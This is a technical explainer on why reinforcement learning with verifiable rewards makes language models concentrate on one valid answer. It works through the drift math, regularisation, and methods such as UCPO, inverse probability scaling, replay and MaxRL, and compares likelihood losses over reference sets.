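With rewards of 0 and 1, J equals Z, so gradient ascent raises a valid answer's score at the rate p_i(1 − Z). The logarithm of p_i / p_j is z_i − z_j, so for two valid answers

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = (1 − Z)(p_i − p_j)

Each sample of either answer has the same advantage, 1 − Z, but the answer the policy samples more often gets more updates in total.

If a policy gives one valid answer with probability 0.4, another with 0.2 and a wrong answer with 0.4, the total probability of a valid answer is Z = 0.6. One step of size 1 changes the three scores by +0.16, +0.08 and −0.24. The probabilities become 0.469, 0.217 and 0.314. Both valid answers are now more likely, but the ratio of the first to the second has risen from 2 to 2 × e^0.08 = 2.17.

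The table shows the same policy over a longer period. One unit of time equals one step of size 1, split into many small increments.

| Accuracy (Z) | First valid answer | Second valid answer | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 4.2 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.88 | 0.11 | 8.1 | 62 |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 23 | 540 |

The second answer gains at first, peaking at about 0.23, and then loses probability to the first.

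Changing the training method mostly changes the speed of learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average updates of Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a maximum-likelihood variant, point in the same direction in this simple model. The same is true of GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. All three therefore reach about the same ratio at a given accuracy if their steps are small.

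When two valid answers are equally likely, training favours neither on average, but chance makes one more likely than the other. Lochab and colleagues simulated a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start. In all five GRPO runs, one correct output came to dominate, but which one varied between runs. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate every time.

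A rare answer has little chance to recover, because training can directly reinforce only the answers that are sampled. With groups of eight samples, an answer with probability 1% appears in only 7.7% of groups.

### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected return itself causes the collapse. They say the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes grows exponentially regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. When rewards are equal, their theorem reduces to the drift formula above.

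d'Aliberti and colleagues state that the policy ends up giving only the valid answer that was most likely at the start, and this is true in the simple model. But the ratio grows exponentially only if 1 − Z stays roughly constant, and 1 − Z shrinks towards zero as accuracy improves. In the example, the ratio takes about 10,000 units of time to reach 100, and by then accuracy is 99.995%. A training run may well stop long before that.

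The same slowdown occurs when outputs are sampled in groups. At 99% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct outputs, and those groups produce no update. If Z is the accuracy and q_i is answer i's share of the correct outputs, the drift between answers i and j equals Z(1 − Z)(q_i − q_j), so for given shares it is fastest at 50% accuracy.

A language model has less protection than this suggests, because it uses the same parameters for different questions. If training on hard questions strengthens a preference for pen names, that preference could carry over to easy questions, even after the easy ones have stopped producing updates of their own.

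The claim that regularisation makes no difference is wrong for the exact optimum. Many trainers subtract a KL penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With β = 0.2, the policy in the example ends with probabilities of 0.664 and 0.332 for the two valid answers and 0.004 for the wrong one. It is right 99.6% of the time, and the first valid answer is still twice as likely as the second.

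An entropy bonus with weight τ instead rewards the policy for spreading its probability across outputs. The optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(reward / τ), as *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) states, so all valid answers are equally likely. Each wrong output still has e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a valid one, although Lochab and colleagues claim that the policy never gives a wrong answer for small enough τ. These small probabilities add up when there are many wrong outputs. With two valid answers, a million wrong ones and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy is right only 4% of the time. It reaches 99% accuracy only if τ is below about 0.056.

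The bonus may help little in practice. In Lochab and colleagues' own experiments, the best of four bonus weights raised the share of mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved within 64 attempts by only 0.19 percentage points.

Maximising entropy over whole paths also favours results that the policy can reach in many ways. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded goals, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. A policy that chose evenly among all successful paths would reach the first goal 83% of the time. The policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached it almost every time, so the bonus in that run was too weak to maintain even that uneven split.

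Plain reward maximisation therefore tends towards collapse, but the speed and extent of the collapse can vary. A penalty can prevent it in theory. Whether it does in a real run depends on the penalty's weight and on how close training gets to the optimum.

### When the reward itself prefers one answer

With a graded matcher, valid answers often get different scores. If an output contains all nine words of a reference plus two harmless ones, its token F1 is 2 × 9 / (11 + 9) = 0.9. An output identical to the reference scores 1, so the highest-scoring policy always copies the reference's wording.

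Groups in which every output is valid now produce updates too. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, an output that scores 0.9 when the other seven score 1 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same advantage a wrong output would get in its place.

The higher-scoring answer may still fall behind at first if the policy rarely samples it. Suppose the policy gives this answer, worth 1, with probability 0.1, the answer worth 0.9 with probability 0.5, and a wrong answer worth 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.55, so the logits of the two valid answers rise at rates of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 and 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. The common answer gains faster despite its lower reward, and the policy may rarely sample the better one by the time the difference in their rewards matters.

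A KL penalty no longer preserves the starting ratio either. It multiplies the ratio by exp(0.1 / β), which is 12 for β = 0.04 and 22,026 for β = 0.01. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a fixed penalty can't stop concentration if the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β.

The same can happen with a binary reward if the model is choosing between methods instead of final answers. If one route through an app succeeds 95% of the time and another 80%, their average rewards differ by 0.15, so preferring the first route is what the trainer asked for.

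### How far trained models concentrate

To measure concentration, a researcher has to decide which outputs count as the same solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of five kinds of task in which a program checks each output and also identifies the solution it uses. In a graph-colouring task, for example, each valid colouring is a separate solution. They measure diversity as the probability that two correct outputs to the same question use different solutions:

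diversity = 1 − Σ q_i²

This measure is 0.5 when the policy splits evenly between two solutions and 0 when it always uses one. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, it doesn't rise just because the policy is right more often.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each kind of task. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number fell to as few as 22.

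Frontier models' answers to these tasks are also highly concentrated on a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all 128 of the harder graphs correctly in eight attempts each, but found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. Even 512 attempts per problem left many known solutions unfound. These tests didn't compare the models with earlier versions, so they don't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning.

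A fall in total variety is weaker evidence, because total variety also includes wrong answers and differences in wording. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) separate the loss of valid strategies from these other changes in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. One of their methods drove the model's word-by-word uncertainty almost to zero early in training, yet the seven-billion-parameter version still got 71% of the MATH500 problems right. They found some loss of valid strategies in every trained model they could measure, though they ran each method only once per model size.

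### Giving rare answers more credit

Two recent methods change how much credit each correct output receives. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, keeps the total credit that GRPO gives to the correct outputs in a group but moves some of it to the less likely ones. If n outputs are correct, output i gets the share

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/p_i) / Σ(1/p_j)

where the sum runs over the correct outputs. Here τ sets how much credit moves, and the main experiments on two of the three models used 0.2.

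Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each output's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, with a lower limit on that share to avoid extreme values. It then computes advantages as usual.

Suppose the policy from the first example produces the common valid answer twice, the rarer one once and the wrong answer once. The advantages are:

| Output | GRPO | UCPO, τ = 0.2 | Inverse probability scaling |
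|---|---|---|---|
| Common valid answer | +0.58 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Common valid answer | +0.58 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Rarer valid answer | +0.58 | +0.64 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.41 |

Under UCPO, the two copies of the common answer still receive more total credit than the rarer answer, 1.10 against 0.64. UCPO therefore slows the drift toward the common answer in this group, while inverse probability scaling reverses it.

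Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, UCPO | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

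UCPO solved more problems within 64 attempts on every model, though the smallest model scored two points lower on a single attempt. Some of these gains rest on very few problems. The largest gain highlighted in the paper, ten points on the 2024 AIME competition, is three problems out of 30. A simpler method that adds an entropy term to the advantages came close to UCPO on the second model, solving 83.1% of problems within 64 attempts.

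Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions have a known, finite set of valid answers. They sampled from the trained policy and measured what share of the valid answers appeared. Inverse probability scaling raised this share from 16.0% with GRPO to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for Boolean programs. *FlowRL* (2025), a method that tries to match the whole distribution of rewards, did about as badly as GRPO. The GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but it did not preserve much variety.

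But the gains depend on the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and lower limit, and with groups of four the result was only 17.6%. A small group gives a poor estimate of how common an answer is.

Inverse probability scaling also works badly with partial credit. At its stable point, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. On the Henry VIII question, suppose the two correct names score 1 and ten wrong palaces each score 0.40 under token F1. The wrong palaces then have a total reward of 4, against 2 for the correct names, so the policy would be wrong two thirds of the time. The method is much safer with a binary matcher, though any method that boosts rare accepted outputs will also boost rare false matches.

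A reference list makes these methods easier to apply because the trainer already knows which reference each output matched. The trainer could group references that differ only in wording, then use the matched reference to identify which answer each output gave.

### Replaying answers the policy has already found

d'Aliberti and colleagues take a different approach. The first time the policy finds a new correct solution to a training question, the trainer stores that output. It then regularly trains the policy to reproduce all the stored solutions to the question, giving each the same weight. In the simple softmax model, replay changes the score of a stored answer in proportion to 1/k − p, where k is the number of stored answers. If the policy gives two stored answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, the changes are in proportion to 0.1 and 0.3. A rare answer thus gets a strong push even if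 the policy no longer samples it.

With a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the share of test problems solved within eight attempts from 44% to 75%, averaged over the five kinds of task. Diversity rose from 0.004 to 0.376. Training Dr. GRPO without replay for 50% longer did not close either gap. Replay also beat UCPO on both measures in the same comparison, although the UCPO paper tested its method on larger models and different tasks.

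Storing only the first solution to each question gave 58% of the gain in diversity, so part of the benefit comes from remembering even one success.

Replay can preserve only answers the policy has already found, while a KL penalty can preserve only those the starting model already gave. Across the three kinds of task where the researchers could compare them, training with a KL penalty was less accurate on average than replay when it kept as much diversity. The penalty did better on two of the three, where the starting model's answers were already varied. Replay has little risk of storing a wrong solution on ModeBench, because its programs check solutions exactly. With an error-prone matcher, replay could store a wrongly accepted answer and keep training on it.

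### Asking for several answers at once

All these methods try to vary a policy's answers across samples. A trainer can instead ask for several answers in one output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give several different candidate answers and rewarded it for the number that were correct. One version also states a confidence for each candidate and is penalised for the squared error of those confidences. Naming several candidates does not game this reward, because the prompt asks for them.

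The table compares this training with ordinary single-answer training, without stated confidences. The researchers drew several separate samples from the single-answer model to make a set of the same size.

| Task | Correct answers per set, single | Correct answers per set, multi | First answer right, single | First answer right, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
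| Questions with missing evidence | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

On medical diagnosis, the multi-answer model's sets contained more correct diagnoses, but its first diagnosis was right less often. The multi-answer training may not have caused this drop. When the researchers simply asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, its first was also right 42% of the time, and its sets contained 0.67 correct diagnoses on average. On programming, the multi-answer model used less than half as many tokens, 235 against 512. However, its programs counted as different if their syntax differed, so they may not have used different methods.

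Like AnsF1, this reward works properly only if the trainer first groups different names for the same answer.

Early concentration can also stop a policy from learning to give complete sets of answers. In *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions with several correct options, where only the full set earned the top reward. They gave more weight to outputs the model was unsure about when calculating GRPO's group mean and standard deviation, and phased out this extra weight during training. On questions about time, a seven-billion-parameter model's rate of fully correct sets rose from 82.2% to 87.5%.

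### When concentration matters

For many tasks, favouring one valid answer does no harm. An agent that has to turn on dark mode needs only one route that works, and always taking the same one makes the agent easier to test. ActionOPD's frequency bonus even encourages a student to prefer its teacher's most common action. If two names for a palace are equally good, a user loses nothing when the model always gives the same one.

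Giving only one answer can be a problem when a question is ambiguous. For example, a patient's symptoms may fit several conditions, and if a model always names the most likely one, a doctor may overlook the others. Asking again won't help much if the model keeps giving the same answer.

Favouring one method can also make repeated sampling less useful, because different methods can solve different questions. Spreading probability over valid answers to the same question doesn't raise pass@k on that question. Suppose method X solves 70% of problems and method Y solves 60%, independently. A policy that always uses X solves 70% however many attempts it gets. A policy that picks between X and Y at random on each attempt solves 65% on the first attempt but 88% within eight. Training for a single attempt favours X, which is the right choice only if the model will get a single attempt and X remains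 available.

Huang and colleagues argue that concentration eventually also reduces accuracy on single attempts. In their experiments, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped abruptly late in training for two model families and five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. To counter this, they prompt the policy with several solution methods during training and balance its progress on them, which improved accuracy by up to 13.4 points over strong baselines.

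Loss of strategies is a plausible cause of these crashes, but other failures look similar. In one run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% as outputs reached the length limit and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

A policy that always prefers one option is also vulnerable if that option disappears. If an app removes one of two payment methods, a policy that always chose the removed one fails until it adapts, but one that chose evenly between them still succeeds half the time. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by generating eight answers to a problem, removing an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checking the same answers again. In all five kinds of task, the policies trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left. When none was left, they needed fewer new attempts to find one.

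## Learning from the references directly instead of rewarding a match

A trainer can also use a reference list without any reward. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so supervised learning can raise the probability of each reference. This works even if the policy never samples a correct answer. It also leaves no matcher to game, because writing "Bonn, Vienna" gains nothing unless that exact text is a reference. But the trainer still has to decide how to combine several references for the same question.

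### Three losses for one reference set

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. If p_i is the probability that the model gives reference i, three common choices are:

- **Every-reference loss**, −Σ log p_i, which is low only if each reference is likely.
- **Set loss**, −log Σ p_i, which depends only on the references' total probability.
- **Best-reference loss**, −log max p_i, which counts only the reference that the model already finds most probable.

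The best-reference loss is the supervised counterpart of the max-over-references reward, with log p_i in place of the matcher's score. Unlike the loss, the reward takes the maximum for each sampled output and then averages over outputs. Under exact match, this average, the expected reward, is the total probability of the references, so the set loss is minus its logarithm.

Suppose the model answers "Mark Twain" with probability 0.6, "Samuel Clemens" with probability 0.1 and a wrong name with probability 0.3. The table gives each objective's value, using natural logarithms, and how strongly one training step pushes each answer's score up or down in the simple softmax model.

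| Objective | Value | "Mark Twain" | "Samuel Clemens" | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every-reference loss | 2.81 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.60 |
| Set loss | 0.36 | +0.26 | +0.04 | −0.30 |
| Best-reference loss | 0.51 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Expected reward | 0.70 | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.21 |

The every-reference loss pushes "Mark Twain" down, although it is correct, because this loss is lowest when both names have probability 0.5. The set loss pushes both names up, but "Mark Twain" six times as hard, so the more probable answer extends its lead, as it does under the reward. This loss is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, however they are split. The best-reference loss treats "Samuel Clemens" as a wrong answer and is lowest when the model always says "Mark Twain". It favours whichever reference is already more probable, much as partial credit draws an output towards its nearest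 reference.

Taking the logarithm matters most when the model gives the correct answers low probability. If "Mark Twain" had a probability of 0.006 and the other name 0.001, the push on "Mark Twain" would be 0.006 under the reward and 0.85 under the set loss.

All three losses still depend on the list being complete. If a valid answer is missing from it, such as "Greenwich Palace in London", they lower its probability as they would for a wrong answer.

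### Committing too early

Much of the early evidence on these losses comes from reference sets in which most entries are wrong. In weakly supervised question answering, the training data gives the final answer but not how to derive it. One question asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The correct derivation is 40 − 36 = 4, but other numbers in the text also produce 4, as in 41 − 37 and 10 − 6. The reference set contains every derivation that produces 4.

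Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, trained models on such sets with the best-reference loss, which they call hard EM. On WikiSQL, where a model writes a database query to answer a question about a table, accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 70.5% for the set loss. On arithmetic questions like the one about field goals, it was 52.8%, compared with 39.7%. They argue that the set loss can be low even if the model puts its probability on accidental derivations, whereas the best-reference loss is based on the assumption that only one derivation is right.

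That assumption doesn't identify the right derivation, so the model chooses one using its own probabilities, which are a poor guide early in training. If 41 − 37 starts out slightly more probable than 40 − 36, training raises the probability of 41 − 37 and lowers that of 40 − 36, so the model is even more likely to choose 41 − 37 next time.

*A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) shows how severe this problem can be. The model was trained on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the longest lists of candidate queries, which averaged 1,555 each. With the best-reference loss, fewer than 14% of its queries were correct. The paper's remedy adds a second model that tries to reconstruct the question from each candidate, and trains on the candidate from which the question is easiest to reconstruct. This raised the share of correct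 queries to about 46%, but 68% returned the right answer, so a reward that checks only the final answer would also credit queries that return it by accident.

Committing early to one reference can do harm even when every reference is valid. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A model uses a single cut-off to label points on a line 0 or 1. Five points at position 1 and one point at −2 must be labelled 1, while four points at −1 can have either label, so labelling everything 1 is correct. But a model whose cut-off starts at 0 labels the points at −1 as 0. The best-reference loss treats this label as correct and keeps training the model on it, so the cut-off settles at −0.55 and the point at −2 stays wrong. Training on the label 1 for the four points would have made the point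 at −2 easy to learn.

They also compared the losses on puzzles with several solutions. The table shows the percentage of these puzzles solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | N-Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every-reference loss | 55.3% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| Set loss | 75.8% | 69.3% | 76.6% |
| Best-reference loss | 77.2% | 70.4% | 76.9% |
| Solution chosen by a second network | 79.7% | 71.6% | 81.7% |

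The every-reference loss did so badly partly because these models fill in all the cells independently. Training on two solutions at once can then produce a mixture of them, as if "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" were combined into "Mark Clemens". A language model writes from left to right and can learn to write "Clemens" only after "Samuel", so the result probably overstates the danger of training language models on every reference.

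The set loss and the best-reference loss differed by at most 1.5 points on all three puzzles but by 13 points on WikiSQL. Ignoring all but one reference therefore seems to help mainly when most of the others are wrong. The second network, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the solution to train on, improved on the best-reference loss by 1.2 to 4.8 points. It can try solutions that the model doesn't currently favour, so the model can move away from a solution it favoured early in training.

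### When likelihood picks the wrong rule

Training questions often come with only one reference, a demonstration of one correct answer. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study how a learner can use such demonstrations to answer new questions correctly, even if its answers differ from those the demonstrator would give. The learner never sees a reward. Besides the demonstrations, it has only a finite list of candidate rules, one of which correctly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way.

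Maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail here even with two candidate rules. Suppose the possible answers to every question are 0 and 1. Under rule A only 0 is correct, and under rule B both are. Rule A is true, so every demonstration is 0. Among the policies that are always correct under at least one rule, any that maximises the likelihood answers 0 to every training question. It may still answer 1 to a new question, because rule B allows this and the likelihood depends only on the training questions. If almost all test questions are new, accuracy can be close to zero however many demonstrations there are.

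This failure depends on an unlucky choice among equally likely policies. A real network trained on thousands of zeros would probably answer 0 to new questions too.

A second theorem removes luck by allowing only one policy per rule, which chooses uniformly among the answers the rule accepts. For example, suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them and a false rule accepts 10. They share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10 and the true rule's policy with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule's policy, which is right only 10% of the time, and more data doesn't change this.

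In both examples, one answer is correct under both rules. Joshi and colleagues' learner finds such answers by giving each rule a weight, which starts at 1. For each question, it gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rules accepting it. It then sees the demonstration and updates the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to 0.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles.
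- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

The number of mistakes is limited even though the learner doesn't know whether its own answer was right. The rules that accept its answer have at least as much total weight as those that accept the demonstrated one, so the rules that accept only the demonstration weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's answer. Doubling the weights of the first group and setting those of the second to 0 therefore never increases the total weight. The true rule's weight never drops to 0 and doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total, the number of rules. A learner with a million candidate rules therefore makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules.

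This method also handles missing references better than exact match does. A rule loses all its weight only if it rejects a demonstrated answer, so a valid answer that nobody demonstrated doesn't count as wrong. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many correct answers a question has.

The obstacle is computation, because a straightforward implementation stores a weight for every rule, and a network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32N) rules. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

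### What returning several answers gains

Demonstrators also make mistakes, and a learner that gives one answer can need a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε² to get within ε of a fallible demonstrator's accuracy. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this falls to 1/ε if the learner can return two or more answers and the best one counts. For ε = 0.01, that means 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Training still uses one demonstrated answer at a time, so the gain comes from the extra answers at test time, not from extra references.

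The paper's explanation uses a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that returns one answer and must be right at least 51% of the time needs many samples to tell which answer is slightly more common. A learner that returns both answers needs no data, because one of them is right.

Returning more answers can further reduce the number of demonstrations needed, though this gain can disappear if one policy has to do well under every candidate reward function at once. The comparison also favours the learner, since it sets the best of several answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. Someone still has to pick the best answer, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for a medical diagnosis.

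### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

The likelihood losses need the probability of each reference, which is hard to compute for a model that reasons before it answers. The probability of "Mark Twain" is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could end in that name, and there are far too many to add up. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) presents MaxRL, a method that aims to maximise log p, where p is the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. MaxRL estimates the gradient of log p from samples. If a reference list defines correctness, log p is the set loss with its sign reversed.

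The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so questions that the policy rarely solves count for more. MaxRL estimates this gradient by averaging ∇log π over only the successful outputs. Ordinary policy gradients sum the same terms but divide by the total number of outputs. In practice, MaxRL changes one line of GRPO, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In a group of four, a single success then gets an advantage of +3 instead of +1.73, while three successes get +0.33 each instead of +0.58.

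The table shows how much weight each method gives to a question's gradient, on average over many samples.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.01 |

MaxRL reaches the weight of 100 only with very large groups, because a group without a success produces no update. With N samples, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is about 15 for a 1% success rate and 16 samples. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that the gradient of log p is an infinite sum of pass@k gradients, each divided by k, and that N samples capture the first N terms. Extra samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary policy gradients they only reduce noise.

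Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons, whereas GRPO's declined relative to the untrained model's when k was large. When a perfect checker picked out correct answers from repeated samples, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. But MaxRL can be slower at first. When they trained a smaller model on one set of school arithmetic problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. MaxRL also requires rewards of 0 or 1, so it can't use a graded matcher directly.

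### Why reweighting questions leaves the balance alone

Pass@k can rise just because a policy solves hard questions more often, even if it always solves each one the same way. A higher pass@k therefore doesn't show that the policy gives more varied correct answers to the same question.

MaxRL multiplies a question's whole gradient by a single weight. In the Mark Twain example, where p is 0.7, the expected-reward pushes of +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21 become +0.26, +0.04 and −0.30. The push on "Mark Twain" is still six times the push on "Samuel Clemens". The policy therefore follows its usual path towards one answer, as d'Aliberti and colleagues proved for the simple softmax model, and the weight changes only how fast it moves.

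How fast the policy moves can still matter if training stops after a fixed number of steps. GRPO gives a question with 99% accuracy about ten times the weight that MaxRL does, so it keeps pushing the policy along that path when there is almost nothing left to learn. MaxRL may preserve more variety on easy questions because it moves the policy less. On hard questions MaxRL gives the larger weight, so it moves the policy more and may preserve less variety.

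An update can change the balance between valid answers to the same question only if it treats them differently. The every-reference loss does this by pushing each listed answer towards an equal share of the probability, as replay does for the answers a policy has already found. But it also pushes wrong references towards an equal share, whereas a reward reinforces a wrong reference only if the policy produces it.
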